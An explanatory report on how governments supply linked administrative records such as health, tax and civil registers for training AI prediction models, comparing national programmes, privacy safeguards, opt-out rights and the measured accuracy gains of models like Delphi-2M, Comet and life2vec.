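# Risks and safeguards when states supply sensitive administrative data for model training

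## What does it mean for a state to supply data for model training?

Administrative data are the records that a public body collects to run a service. For example, a hospital records diagnoses to treat patients, and a tax office records salaries to work out tax bills. *What is administrative data?*, an introduction from ADR UK, the British programme that links such records for researchers, also includes records from schools, courts and the benefits system, along with births, deaths and marriages, the electoral register and the census. Using these records later for a different purpose, such as research, is called secondary use.

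Training an AI model is one such secondary use. A model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program makes good predictions about a large body of examples. The trained program uses the weights but no longer needs the examples. So a state that supplies administrative data for training has to keep track of both the records and the weights, which can be held by different parties.

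### Why the records are sensitive

People can decline to answer a survey, but they cannot lawfully decline to have a tax record, and they can avoid a hospital record only by staying away from hospitals. ADR UK counts the broad coverage of administrative data as a strength, since surveys miss the people who do not respond. This coverage also makes the data sensitive, because the people in the files had no real choice about being there.

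Denmark shows how extensively a state can supply administrative data. The state gives every resident a personal number at birth or on immigration. According to *Physical robustness and resilience among long-lived female siblings*, its civil register has covered the whole population since April 1968, names each person's parents, siblings and spouse, and never reissues a number. All the national registers use that number, so a researcher can join one person's hospital diagnoses to their prescriptions, schooling and income. Officials built the health registers for public administration, and researchers began using them later. *Catalogue of multimorbidity mean based severity and associational prevalence rates*, a study of chronic illness, linked six registers for 4,555,439 residents aged 16 or over. Danish law does not require informed consent for register-based studies, according to the methods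 section of *Self-harm and violent criminality linked with parental death during childhood*.

According to the ONS, Britain's statistics office, most of the value of administrative data comes from linking records. Linking also creates most of the danger. A tax record on its own reveals a person's income, but linked to records of a psychiatric admission, a divorce and a school exclusion, it reveals much of that person's life.

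### How a record becomes training data

The table shows the medical history of an invented patient, Maria, in roughly the format that Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) used for their model Delphi-2M in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*. They trained it on data from 402,799 members of UK Biobank, a cohort of British volunteers whose files include hospital, GP and death records. The table's codes come from ICD-10, the international classification of diseases.

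| Age | What happened | Entry in the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Born, female | Female |
| 31 | Diabetes in pregnancy | O24 |
| 38 | Nothing | No event |
| 47 | High blood pressure | I10 |
| 52 | Type 2 diabetes | E11 |
| 56 | Heart attack | I21 |

Each entry is a token, an item from a fixed vocabulary, paired with Maria's age in days. Shmatko and colleagues added "no event" entries as filler at random, on average one every five years, so that the model would still have input during long healthy stretches. They kept only the first occurrence of each diagnosis, so a second heart attack would not appear.

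During training, the model predicts the next entry in a person's history. Given Maria's sequence up to the diabetes at 52, it assigns a daily rate, λ, to every possible next entry. The probability that entry *j* comes next is its share of the total, λ_j / Σλ_i. The training procedure then computes a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the true next entry, the heart attack. If P was 2%, the penalty is about 3.9; a small change to the weights that raises P to 5% cuts the penalty to 3.0. A further penalty covers timing, and it is higher if the model predicted the next event within weeks or only after decades. Shmatko and colleagues ran 200,000 rounds of training with 128 histories in each, so training used the average person's history more than sixty times.

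A rate of 0.0001 a day for heart attack means a chance of about 3.6% within a year. The model can also simulate the rest of a life by repeatedly drawing the next event at random according to its rates and adding it to the sequence. Its output then has the same form as the records it was trained on.

Developers still disagree about the details. *Exploring Scaling Laws for EHR Foundation Models* (2025) describes timelines with extra tokens for the gaps between events. It also cuts each patient's sequence separately, because an earlier system, ETHOS, joined all the patients' sequences and cut the result at fixed lengths, so it sometimes used one person's history to predict another person's next event. *Representation Before Training* (Lee, Solo and colleagues, 2026) compared 156 models trained on American hospital stays and found the gap tokens unnecessary, because using only the order of events,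 or the time since admission, gave shorter inputs and marginally better predictions.

Nothing in the method is specific to medicine, since a benefit claim, a change of school or a border crossing is also recorded as a dated entry with a code.

### Why developers want whole populations

Delphi-2M is tiny by current standards, at about 2.2 million weights. Shmatko and colleagues tried other sizes and found that roughly 2 million weights worked best for the 400,000 histories they had. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained Comet, a family of models, on 115 billion medical events from 118 million patients. This was enough data to support a model of 1 billion weights, and predictions improved consistently as the models grew. The two results are only loosely comparable, because Comet's sequences include laboratory results and medication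 orders while Delphi-2M's consist mostly of first diagnoses. Both suggest that a larger model predicts better when there are enough records to train it.

Few organisations hold as many records as Comet was trained on. Its data come from a pool run by Epic, an American supplier of hospital software, and governed by a council of the participating health systems. The pool combines records from 310 health systems, and only contributors can access the data or the applications built on it. A government with linked national registers has already done much of the work of combining records.

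Governments' own reasons to share data include better public services, research into social problems, help for the domestic AI industry, and AI products aimed at particular development needs (Rogerson, Rahim and colleagues, 2024, *The Role of Government as a Provider of Data for Artificial Intelligence*).

### De-identified, pseudonymised and anonymous

Officials usually promise to strip the records of identity before they share them, and three words for this are easy to confuse.

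*De-identified* data have lost the names and other direct identifiers. Maria's name, address and personal number are gone, and her sequence of diagnoses remains.

*Pseudonymised* data carry a code in place of the identifier. Maria becomes, say, patient 7F3K, and a public office keeps the list that connects the code to her. The code lets the office add next year's hospital visits to the right sequence, but anyone who has the list can also use the code to identify Maria.

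*Anonymous* data are data from which no one can identify a person by any means they are reasonably likely to use. A count of heart attacks by region and decade will normally qualify. The law has its own test for anonymity, which is hard to apply to a trained model.

Removing names does not make data anonymous. A colleague who knows Maria's birthday and the date of her heart attack can work out her age that day and search the data for a heart attack at exactly that age. Even a large file may contain only a handful, and knowing that she had diabetes in pregnancy could settle which one is hers. Rogerson and colleagues define anonymisation as removing identifying details so that tracing becomes impossible, which blurs the difference between the two, although they concede that it is difficult to achieve perfectly. British law treats them as separate conditions. As ADR UK summarises the Digital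 Economy Act 2017, public authorities may share de-identified information for research provided that no individual can be identified from it and the research serves the public.

Training sharpens the difficulty. The model needs the sequence, with its order and timing intact, and the sequence is what makes Maria recognisable.

### Five routes from the state to a model

Rogerson and colleagues sort data-sharing schemes by the number of parties: one supplier to one user, one to many, or many to many. This helps with drafting agreements, but privacy depends more on who ends up holding the records and who ends up holding the model weights.

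| Route | Who holds the records | Who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | Anyone | Anyone who trains a model on them |
| Download under contract | The state and the developer | The developer |
| Access inside a secure research environment | The state | The state, unless it lets the model out |
| Training sent to the data | The state | Usually the developer |
| The state trains and shares only the model | The state | The state alone, or anyone if it publishes the weights |

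Public release suits data that are not about individuals. Chile's government, for instance, runs a portal of datasets under an open licence. Releasing person-level records is a problem because it cannot be undone. NHS England, which runs the English health service, is piloting a cautious variant of public release, using artificial tables that copy the structure and volume of the real ones but not the relationships between fields. Developers can test code on these tables but cannot use them to learn about disease.

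Under a contract, the state sends a copy of the data and relies on the developer to keep its promises. Taiwan adds patient permission by letting people authorise apps vetted by the national health insurer to receive their data through a service called the Health Passbook. Rogerson and colleagues suggest that a supplier can have the data destroyed when the licence ends, but this does not affect a model the developer has already trained.

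A secure research environment is a controlled computer system in which approved users analyse data without taking them away. *Cohort profile and representativeness of participants in the Danish monozygotic twin study* describes this arrangement at Statistics Denmark, where de-identified datasets stay on the agency's servers and researchers reach them over a secure connection. In Britain, UKRI, the national research funder, supports ADR UK's network of such environments, and a set of tests called the Five Safes commonly governs who gets access and what they may take out. If a researcher trains a model inside the environment, someone must then decide whether the weights may be taken out.

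A state can also have the training done where its records are held. In federated learning, the usual form of this, each record holder trains a copy of the model on its own machines and returns only the changes to the weights, which a coordinator combines. Shmatko and colleagues used a simpler arrangement to test Delphi-2M on 1.93 million Danes, taking the finished weights to the Danish data and leaving them unchanged. Average accuracy fell only slightly, from 0.69 to 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This portability helps scientists but makes it harder to control where the weights go.

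In the remaining route, the state trains the model itself. The taxonomy in Rogerson and colleagues leaves this route out because it covers only ways of giving access to data. This route is attractive because no records move. But a model can retain details of the people in its training data, so the arrangement is only as private as the model's weights.

### A checklist for governments

The work by Rogerson and colleagues is the nearest thing to an international manual on the subject. The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body that had joined forces with the OECD a few months earlier, published it in November 2024. The OECD hosts it, but neither organisation's members approved it. It guides officials in deciding what problem the data should help to solve, how the data will reach users, and who will oversee the scheme. It lists thirty questions to accompany these three decisions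 and advises officials to proceed when the answer to all of them is yes. Before considering the questions, a government needs a law on data sharing and a regulator with enough authority that the government cannot ignore it. Teams in Uruguay, Türkiye and the Nigerian state of Jigawa tried out a draft. The Turkish team planned to share workplace health and safety records, stripped of identifying details, so that AI could better predict accident risk.

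Much of this is sensible, but it fits a traditional data-sharing project better than model training. None of the thirty questions is about who keeps the trained model. The closest are about sharing benefits fairly, and Rogerson and colleagues count AI systems among those benefits. Another question requires that the data be limited to what the use case needs, to prevent what they call "function creep". But Waxler and colleagues say an advantage of models like Comet is that nobody has to specify the tasks in advance, and they tested theirs on 78 tasks. It is hard to see how an official could say in advance which records such a model needs.

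The advice on consent has a similar gap. Rogerson and colleagues hold that sharing personal data needs consent in almost all circumstances, which fits Taiwan's app well but not Denmark's registers.

### What "trustworthy AI" means

The usual definition of trustworthy AI comes from two 2019 documents, neither of them legally binding. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which the organisation's member governments adopted and last revised in May 2024, sets out five principles: growth that benefits everyone; respect for law, rights and democracy, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, now endorse them. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written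 by an expert group, defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and states that all three are necessary and none is sufficient alone. It develops this definition into seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, societal well-being and accountability.

Five of the demands bear directly on a state that supplies data.

The European guidelines pair privacy with data governance, which covers the quality of the data and legitimate access to them, so a scheme can fall short of the guidelines without leaking any data. American practice lags behind this principle. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the US federal auditor GAO, compared the White House budget office's AI guidance with ten privacy challenges identified by a panel of experts and found that the guidance fully addressed two.

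The OECD's accountability principle includes being able to trace the datasets, processes and decisions behind a system. For a data supplier, that means knowing which records went into which model and where the model is now.

The OECD's call for transparency asks for plain information about the sources of data only "where feasible and useful", to help people affected by a system's output. That may not help Maria, who may never encounter a system trained on her record. Rogerson and colleagues would give her more, because they want data subjects to see who holds their data and why.

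The best argument for states supplying data for model training is fairness. UK Biobank's volunteers are whiter, richer and better educated than the British population, whereas whole-population records do not depend on who volunteers.

Accuracy, which the European guidelines place under robustness, points in the opposite direction, because administrative records also reflect how a service keeps its files. ADR UK's *Getting started with administrative data* lists as its first challenge that the data were not collected for research. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, for example, Delphi-2M predicts rates ten times higher, on average, in people who already have some other hospital record. Part of that gap reflects illness, but Shmatko and colleagues concluded that part is an artefact of whose hospital files they had.

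## Which national programmes supply such data, and on what terms?

Governments have announced more programmes than they have built. As of December 2026, a researcher with the right approvals can train a model on Denmark's linked registers, on Finnish or French health records, or on English hospital data inside a secure research environment. The two most ambitious schemes are still years away. Britain expects its Health Data Research Service to be fully operational in December 2030, and the European Union's rules on opening health records to researchers start to apply in March 2029. The United States faces considerable political pressure to link records but has no settled scheme for training models on them.

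### Britain's Health Data Research Service

The Health Data Research Service (HDRS) is a government-owned company covering all four UK nations. The government announced it after the Sudlow Review found that access to British health data was slow and fragmented. According to the OECD's *UK Health Data Research Service (HDRS)* (2026), it will build on the NHS's existing secure data environments (the NHS's term for secure research environments) and give researchers a "single front door".

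The fullest account of the Health Data Research Service's terms comes from its chair, Nicola Blackwood, and its chief executive, Melanie Ivarsson, who gave evidence in June 2026 to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Innovation in the NHS* (2026) inquiry. The service has £500 million from the government and £100 million from Wellcome, a medical charity, spread over five years. After that it must fund itself from fees, which will cover the full cost of what it provides. Ivarsson said she had heard of researchers who had a child, or even two, took full maternity leave, and came back to find that their data had still not arrived. Her first measure of success will be how long access takes.

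The core of the service will be GP records, joined to hospital, prescribing and death records. Researchers want the GP records most, but these are also the hardest to get. Each of some 6,000 practices is legally responsible for its own patients' files. A committee member relayed proposals that HDRS take over that responsibility, but Ivarsson said only that her team was still working on the question. The service has also begun talking to other departments about education and environmental data, though she stressed that any such step would need great care.

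Ivarsson was clearer about AI. Developers may train models on the data, but only inside "air-locked" research environments. The data cannot leave, the service will audit all activity, and staff will review any output before releasing it. When a committee member asked whether universities or companies might one day hold the data on their own secure platforms, Ivarsson replied that HDRS would start as a reading library, not a lending library. She did not rule out lending later if the technology made it safe. The board can change any of these policies.

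The parts that work today are older than HDRS. They include eleven regional secure data environments in England; OpenSAFELY, which lets researchers analyse GP records without seeing them; and DigiTrials, which helps find patients for clinical trials. About half of the first year's budget goes on keeping such systems running. The company itself had nine staff in June. In December it announced its first large batch of research, eleven projects worth £7.2 million, alongside 43 technology projects (HDRS, *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments*, 2026). One links 750,000 heart scans to patients' wider records. Another compares children's treatment across fourteen hospitals. The projects HDRS lists first mainly join up records, which has to happen before anyone can train much on them.

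The UK offers computing power as well as data. The government's *National Data Library* (2026) progress update describes pairing Isambard AI, a public supercomputer, with the research environment of Genomics England, the state-owned company that sequences patients' DNA. Researchers can run large models there without removing the genomes.

### The National Data Library

The UK's National Data Library does not yet supply tax, benefit or school records to AI developers. The government has backed it with more than £100 million, and the OECD's *UK National Data Library (NDL)* (2026) lists businesses among its intended users and support for AI among its aims. So far it consists of a new version of data.gov.uk, the government's open data website since 2010, which officials relaunched under the new name in June 2026.

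*The National Data Library roadmap* (2026) reports that, as of October, the team had published more than 70 pages of curated datasets on subjects such as transport and land, and removed over 60,000 broken links. It lists helping users with data "beyond open data" under "Later", a heading for aims that the team has not committed to. Hosting data and providing tools for exchanging it are out of scope.

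Person-level records come in only through side projects called "kickstarters", five of which the government announced in January. One would explore linking data on earnings, benefits and energy use to find households that need help with their bills. The two aimed most directly at AI use legal documents from the National Archives and weather data from the Met Office, which pose little privacy risk. A separate programme, Better Outcomes through Linked Data, already joins records from the justice, health, housing and education departments and from police forces. It aims to improve services and inform policy, and the government does not mention training models on the data in its update.

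Horton (2026) reports in *UK public data ‘not yet usable’ for AI* that the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit that works on access to data, built a prototype called NDL-Lite from more than 100,000 public datasets. The institute tested how well AI systems could use the data, with poor results. Several datasets labelled "crime" were separate local authority releases that could not be combined because they shared no standard. One Home Office dataset had not changed since 2018, and a newer version was unavailable through the statistics office's automated service. These problems made it difficult even to follow recorded crimes through to charges or convictions. When official data were hard to reach or interpret, the AI systems fell back on news articles and commercial databases.

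The Institute tested AI systems that look up information, rather than model training, and used only public datasets. Its findings therefore don't show the condition of hospital or benefit files. They do suggest that a government can't open its records to AI just by putting them all behind one website, because people must first agree on definitions of terms such as "crime".

### The European Health Data Space

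The European Health Data Space is an EU regulation that came into force in March 2025. It gives patients and doctors access to records across borders and also covers secondary use, meaning the reuse of records for purposes other than care. *Understanding the European Health Data Space* (Raj, 2026) explains that the regulation adds rules for health data to the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, and does not replace it. The records include insurers' files on reimbursements and prescriptions as well as doctors' notes.

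Suppose a company in Lisbon wants to train a model like Delphi-2M on Portuguese and Spanish hospital records once the rules apply. It would start with a public catalogue, because each country must publish descriptions of its datasets and the European Commission must connect the national lists. Datasets built with public money will carry a quality label covering, among other things, how much of the population they represent and whether anyone has checked them for bias. The label should help developers spot the sort of skew that UK Biobank's volunteers introduce.

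The company would then apply to a health data access body, a public authority that each country must set up to decide on requests according to their purpose. Mondaq's *European Health Data Space Regulation sets requirements for electronic health record systems*, a legal summary, lists training, testing and evaluating algorithms and AI systems among the permitted purposes, and industry among the permitted applicants. Article 54 of the regulation prohibits using the data to make decisions that harm a person, set worse terms for insurance or credit, decide on job offers, advertise, or develop harmful products such as tobacco or weapons.

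If the application succeeds, the company receives a permit lasting up to ten years. It gets anonymised data by default, and pseudonymised data if it can show that anonymised data would not serve its purpose. A developer of a model that learns from the order and timing of events could easily show this. The company works on the data inside a secure processing environment and does not receive a copy. The Commission may run a joint environment if two or more countries ask for one. The regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law portal, requires access bodies to keep the personal data in the Union or in a country whose data protection law the Commission has found adequate. The company may not try to re-identify anyone, and it may take only non-personal data out of the environment.

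None of this is running yet. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327* (2025) lists start dates in March 2027, 2029, 2031 and 2035. Most rules on secondary use apply from 2029, and those on genetic and clinical trial data from 2031. The 2035 date is for countries outside the EU that want to connect to HealthData@EU, the system that will link the national bodies. The Commission has until 26 March 2027 to settle that system's security requirements. The *EU-Kommission* notice on forschungsdaten.info, a German research data portal, invites comments on a draft.

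### The national systems that already work in Europe

Denmark has let researchers use its registers for decades without asking for consent, on servers that the statistics office controls. Finland's system is closer to the European design. Its 2019 Act on the Secondary Use of Health and Social Data created Findata, an authority that has issued permits for the use of health and social care records since 2020. Researchers work in Findata's secure environment or in another that has passed an audit, and they may publish only anonymous results.

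Under the Finnish law as passed in 2019, researchers and companies could apply for a permit to use individual records for scientific research. For "development and innovation", which would cover much commercial AI, applicants could get only aggregated statistics, which cannot be used to train a model like Delphi-2M. The European regulation treats product development as part of scientific research, so it is considerably more generous to industry than the law in Finland, which pioneered the system.

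A 2019 French law set up the Health Data Hub to open up the national health data system, which links insurance claims, hospital stays and causes of death for almost the whole population. A project must serve the public interest, and it needs clearance from the CNIL, the French data protection regulator, unless it follows a standard method. Companies may apply, but the law bans all applicants from using the data to promote health products to doctors and hospitals or to adjust insurance cover or premiums according to a person's risk.

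The Hub's troubles have mostly been about where the computing happens. A secure research environment can keep researchers from taking data away but still leave open who controls the machines. The Hub launched on Microsoft's cloud, and in 2020 opponents went to the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, arguing that American authorities could demand the data. The court declined to suspend the Hub but ordered extra precautions, and the health minister promised to move it to another provider within two years. In December 2023 the CNIL, with evident regret, authorised a new Hub database on Microsoft's servers for three years because it had found no European supplier that could meet the need.

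### The United States and Canada

In the United States the federal government is seeking more records, and the rules on what happens to them afterwards are weak. Executive Order 14243, which President Trump signed in March 2025, directs agencies to eliminate "information silos" and share data with one another as widely as possible. A more cautious plan came from an official advisory committee in 2022. It proposed a National Secure Data Service that would let researchers analyse federal records where they are held, and Congress authorised the service that year. OpenMined's *Eliminating Silos Without Sacrificing Privacy* argues that the order makes the committee's approach more urgent. OpenMined develops software for analysing data remotely, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but it is right that the order tells agencies to share data while the technical protections are in a separate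 plan.

Health records are the most contentious case. Since spring 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, has sought federal access to Americans' medical records to investigate whether vaccines cause autism. Researchers established long ago that they do not. Jennifer Oliva, a law professor at Indiana University, explains in Techdirt's *RFK Jr. Wants Your Medical Records* (2026) that HIPAA, the federal law on medical privacy, gives less protection than most people suppose. It binds hospitals, doctors and insurers, but allows them to release records without the patient's authorisation in about a dozen situations, including research, law enforcement and "essential government functions". HIPAA's limits no longer apply once the records reach someone the law does not bind.

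Patients therefore have little say in whether their records reach a developer, and no federal body is responsible for deciding which developers may train on them. Private data pools, such as the one Epic runs for its hospital customers, fill this gap. The government may now help to create another. In November 2026 Rafid Fadul announced Harbor Health Cloud, a project to make scans and pathology slides from different hospitals usable together, backed by ARPA-H, the federal agency for ambitious health research. *ARPA-H backs a national marketplace for hospital scans and pathology slides* (Deans, 2026) presents it as a national marketplace, but so far it has only been announced.

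Canada's health data is hard to share nationally because the provinces run health care and hold the records. The federal government's AI strategy, published in 2026, makes sharing health data between provinces a central aim and promises to preserve privacy. The main platform for this, VITAL, has received more than $100 million. It uses federated learning, so the records stay in each province and only the models move.

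Dean Regier and Bret Nestor, health researchers at the University of British Columbia, argue in Canada Healthwatch's *Health data sharing across provinces is the cornerstone* (2026) that this design moves the privacy problem from the dataset to the model, whose weights can reveal the data it was trained on. They support connecting the data, and their own research found strong support for sharing among cancer patients, provided there is protection against re-identification. But they want provinces to demand independent testing against privacy attacks before joining, and to repeat it as attacks improve. That seems a modest request, since the platform's entire claim to privacy depends on sharing models.

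### Japan and South Korea

Under Japan's Next-Generation Medical Infrastructure Act, in force since 2018, the government certifies private businesses to collect hospital records, anonymise them and supply them to researchers and companies, including drug makers. Hospitals must notify patients before sharing their records, and patients can refuse. Anonymisation removes rare diagnoses and unusual values, which are often the most useful data for training a medical model. A 2023 amendment, in effect since April 2024, therefore added a category of pseudonymised data that keeps more detail and is available only to users the government has certified.

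South Korea's national health insurance records cover practically everyone. Amendments to its Personal Information Protection Act in 2020 let organisations use pseudonymised data without consent for statistics, scientific research and archiving, and research for commercial ends can qualify. The law left data holders a good deal of discretion. In 2021 the agency that reviews insurance claims approved private insurers' requests for its pseudonymised data, but within months the National Health Insurance Service, which holds much of the same information, turned down similar requests.

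### The terms side by side

| Programme | Data | Who may train, and may companies? | Where the computing happens | Can people refuse? | May the trained model leave? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Health Data Research Service | GP, hospital, prescribing and death records | Approved researchers, including companies | Secure research environments | In England, through the national opt-out | Only after review; no published rule on weights | First projects funded; full service due December 2030 |
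| UK: National Data Library | Open government datasets | Anyone | The user's own machines | Does not arise | Yes | Website running; sensitive data only an aim |
| EU: European Health Data Space | Health records and insurance claims; genetic data from 2031 | Permit holders, including companies | Secure environments, normally inside the EU | Yes, without giving a reason | Only if the weights are non-personal data | In force; secondary use from March 2029 |
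| Finland: Findata | Health and social care records | Permit holders, for research; statistics only for product development | Findata's environment or another audited one | Only by objecting under the GDPR | Only as an anonymous result | Operating since 2020 |
| France: Health Data Hub | Insurance claims, hospital stays, causes of death | Public-interest projects, including companies' | The Hub's platform or another approved system | Yes | Only if anonymous | Operating |
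| US: federal plans | Medical records; federal agencies' files | No common rule | No single place | Often not | No common rule | Order to share in force; imaging marketplace announced |
| Canada: VITAL | Provincial health records | A matter for the provinces | Inside each province | Depends on provincial law | Yes, by design | Funded |
| Japan: certified intermediaries | Records from participating hospitals | Researchers and companies; certified users only for pseudonymised data | Mostly the user's own systems | Yes | Yes, for anonymised data | Operating since the first certification in December 2019 |
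| South Korea: insurance records | Claims for almost the whole population | Researchers; companies case by case | The agencies' closed analysis systems | Not once the data are pseudonymised | Up to the agency | Operating |

### Who decides whether the weights may leave

Nearly every programme in the table has a firm rule about records, but few have one about weights, though Canada's platform could not work without letting models leave. In Britain, whether weights can be released depends on what counts as an "output". Ivarsson told the Lords that staff would review outputs before release, and that checking them is at present "a very manual process", which HDRS may try to automate. Staff can check a table of averages by hand for cells that describe too few people, but they cannot check two million weights that way.

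In the EU, the Lisbon company can download its own model only if the weights are not personal data. In that case, the rule that the access body must delete the data within six months of the permit's expiry does not apply to the model. The regulation also has an intermediate category. Some non-personal data count as "highly sensitive" when they are transferred outside the EU, because someone might re-identify people by means beyond those reasonably likely to be used, and the Commission can attach protective measures to such transfers. This provision could suit trained models well, although it mentions small groups of patients and does not mention weights.

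The British group medConfidential, which campaigns on the confidentiality of NHS records, proposes in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that developers build and test models inside the environment, leave them there, and take out only what they have learned. Its example is the RECOVERY trial's finding that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, helped certain groups of Covid patients, which doctors could check and act on without any model. The proposal suits research that ends in a finding, but it suits a model like Delphi-2M much less well, because such a model offers a separate prediction for each patient, and a hospital cannot get those predictions without running the weights somewhere. Blackwood's own example of success, a cancer algorithm called PRRDetect that researchers developed with Genomics England, is already in use.

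### What a refusal covers

Patients in England can set a national data opt-out, and Ivarsson put the share who have done so at 3% to 5% of the population, which would be roughly two to three million people. According to the National Data Guardian, England's official adviser on patient confidentiality, the opt-out covers research and planning but not a person's own care. It applies only to what the NHS calls confidential patient information, and NHS policy has been that it does not apply once the data are anonymised to the regulator's standard. Blackwood told the Lords that HDRS would concentrate at first on research without consent, using de-identified data. How far an opt-out applies will therefore depend on how officials classify the data, as it did for Foresight, a model that researchers trained on the de-identified records of 57 million people in England.

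*HDRS could be good* (2026), by the campaign group medConfidential, asks the service to decide now that it will not process the records of anyone who has opted out of research, whatever the legal position. That rule would be simple and easy to explain. The loss of data would be small, with 95% or more of patients still included, but the loss of accuracy might be larger if those who opt out differ from the rest. Ivarsson said that opt-out rates do vary by region and background. The group's *HDRUK as England plus 3* (2025) also points out that Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland would need an equivalent of the English opt-out.

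The European right is stronger on paper. Under Article 71 of the regulation, people can opt out at any time without giving a reason and can later reverse that choice, although countries may make exceptions for certain public-interest uses. But an opt-out affects only permits that an access body issues afterwards. If the Lisbon company receives a ten-year permit in 2030 and Maria opts out in 2031, the company may continue training with her record until 2040. South Korean law removes the right to have processing stopped once the data are pseudonymised. Taiwan's constitutional court ruled against a similar arrangement in 2022, holding that people must have some way to refuse the secondary use of their national insurance records.

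### Judging the company or judging the purpose

Programmes also differ in how they decide which companies get access. Britain has mostly based this decision on who is applying. *Health data research explained*, from HDR UK, the national institute for health data research, lists companies among possible users if they work in partnership with the NHS. HDRS intends to approve both the researcher and the research. It has not yet decided whether to give British or small companies better terms, and as a state-owned company it must follow subsidy and procurement rules.

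The EU assesses applications mainly by purpose, so a technology company and a university with the same project should get the same answer. This is fairer, and it lets an access body turn down a respectable applicant with a bad project. It works less well for general-purpose models. A developer can truthfully describe a project as predicting disease, and an insurer could later use the model to set premiums, which is a prohibited use of the data. A data permit does not by itself settle whether the prohibition still applies to the weights once they leave the secure environment.

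A company or university outside the EU may apply for data there only if its country has joined the European system or gives EU applicants access on terms no more restrictive than Europe's. This rule may restrain foreign universities more than foreign technology companies, since an American developer with a subsidiary in Dublin could presumably apply as an Irish company. *Pharmaceutical industry priorities for the Health Data Research Service*, from the British trade body ABPI, calls for HDRS to be one node in a global network of accredited environments, arguing that research into rare diseases often cannot take place in a single country. That is a good argument for rare diseases, where no country has enough patients.

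## What does training on national records gain?

Models trained on national records usually predict better than simpler methods, though often by a small margin. Whether they need everyone's records depends on the question, since a model needs far fewer records to predict a common event than a rare disease. Developers have not yet shown that these models improve anyone's health.

### How much better the predictions are

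The best-known attempt to learn from a whole country's records is the Danish model life2vec, described in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained it on register entries from 2008 to 2015, including diagnoses, salaries, job types, benefits and changes of address. It first learned to fill in events they had hidden, then to predict whether someone aged 30 to 55 would survive the four years from January 2016, which is hard because few people die at those ages. It scored 0.41 on a correlation measure where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, 11% better than alternatives that included life tables, logistic regression and older neural networks. This is a real improvement, but the model is still far from able to predict an individual's death.

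*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test of this approach, a Dutch contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some of them could train on registers covering the full population. They competed on F1, which combines the share of new parents a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. A version of life2vec, which reads the records as a sequence, scored 0.57. Decision trees, a much older method that needs less computing power, scored 0.59, and a formula using a few basic demographic facts scored 0.19. The registers therefore contained a lot of useful information, but reading them as a sequence did not improve the predictions. The organisers had withheld medical records as too sensitive, which may have hurt the sequence model most.

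Studies of health models mostly report a different score, the AUC, and Delphi-2M's 0.67 in Denmark is an AUC. It is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who later fell ill than to a randomly chosen person who did not. A gain of 0.01 means the model ranks one more pair in every hundred correctly.

Delphi-2M had an average AUC of 0.76 for predicting the next diagnosis among UK Biobank members it had not trained on, and 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. Shmatko and colleagues found it about as good as the risk scores doctors already use for heart disease and dementia, and better than those for death. It predicted diabetes less well than a single blood test, HbA1c. Its simulations of people's future health were weaker. In simulations starting at age 60, 17% of the diagnoses in the first year were correct, compared with 12% to 13% using age and sex alone. Twenty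 years later, less than 14% were correct.

Epic's Comet was tested against stronger models, because Waxler and colleagues trained separate models for each task and compared Comet with the best of them. Comet did better on most complications of diabetes and on flare-ups of four out of five chronic illnesses. It did worse on every diagnosis they tested in patients starting or changing cholesterol treatment, and they could not explain why. For new diseases in the general population, it did worse on five of six by AUC, but better on all six by a measure more suited to rare outcomes.

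Epic has since renamed the family Curiosity and extended it to children. In *Curiosity-0826-4B*, Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026) report an AUC of 0.799 for predicting which adults will return to hospital within 30 days, up from 0.772 for the previous version.

The smallest average gain comes from Austria. Ledebur, Devetak and Klimek (2026), in *Sequence models reveal diagnosis accumulation pathways beyond comorbidity burden*, compared a sequence model with predictions based on age, sex and the Elixhauser score, which adds up 31 kinds of illness. The model did better for 93 of 131 disease groups, but the median gain was 0.006, or six more pairs in a thousand ranked correctly.

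Averages can hide useful differences between patients, however. Among patients to whom the simple method gave the same risk, about 53%, Ledebur and colleagues compared the fifth that the model rated riskiest with the fifth it rated safest. Within five years, 61% of the first group had died in hospital or developed two new kinds of disease, compared with 49% of the second. The first group also averaged 5.1 earlier hospital visits, compared with 3.2 for the second, so a better simple score might find many of the riskier patients too.

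| Model | People in the data | What it predicts | Result against a simpler method | Tested on another population? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| life2vec | About 6 million Danes | Death within four years | 11% better | No |
| Dutch contest | About 4 million for training | A child within three years | Sequence model 0.57, decision trees 0.59 (F1) | No |
| Delphi-2M | 402,799 British volunteers | More than 1,000 diseases | Level with clinical scores for heart disease and dementia | Yes, on 1.93 million Danes |
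| Comet | 118 million US patients | 78 medical and hospital tasks | Won or drew on most | Not outside Epic's pool |
| Curiosity | 172 million US patients | Return to hospital, among others | 0.799 against 0.719 (AUC) | Not outside Epic's pool |
| Austrian hospital model | 7.4 million patients | 131 groups of disease | Median gain of 0.006 (AUC) | No |

### Does it take a whole population?

The best evidence that scale helps is still Comet's steady improvement with model size, which Waxler and colleagues found had not yet levelled off on most tasks. But all three sizes of Comet were trained on the same pool of patients, so the comparison shows the effect of a bigger model and more training. It gives little evidence of how Comet would have done with a tenth as many patients.

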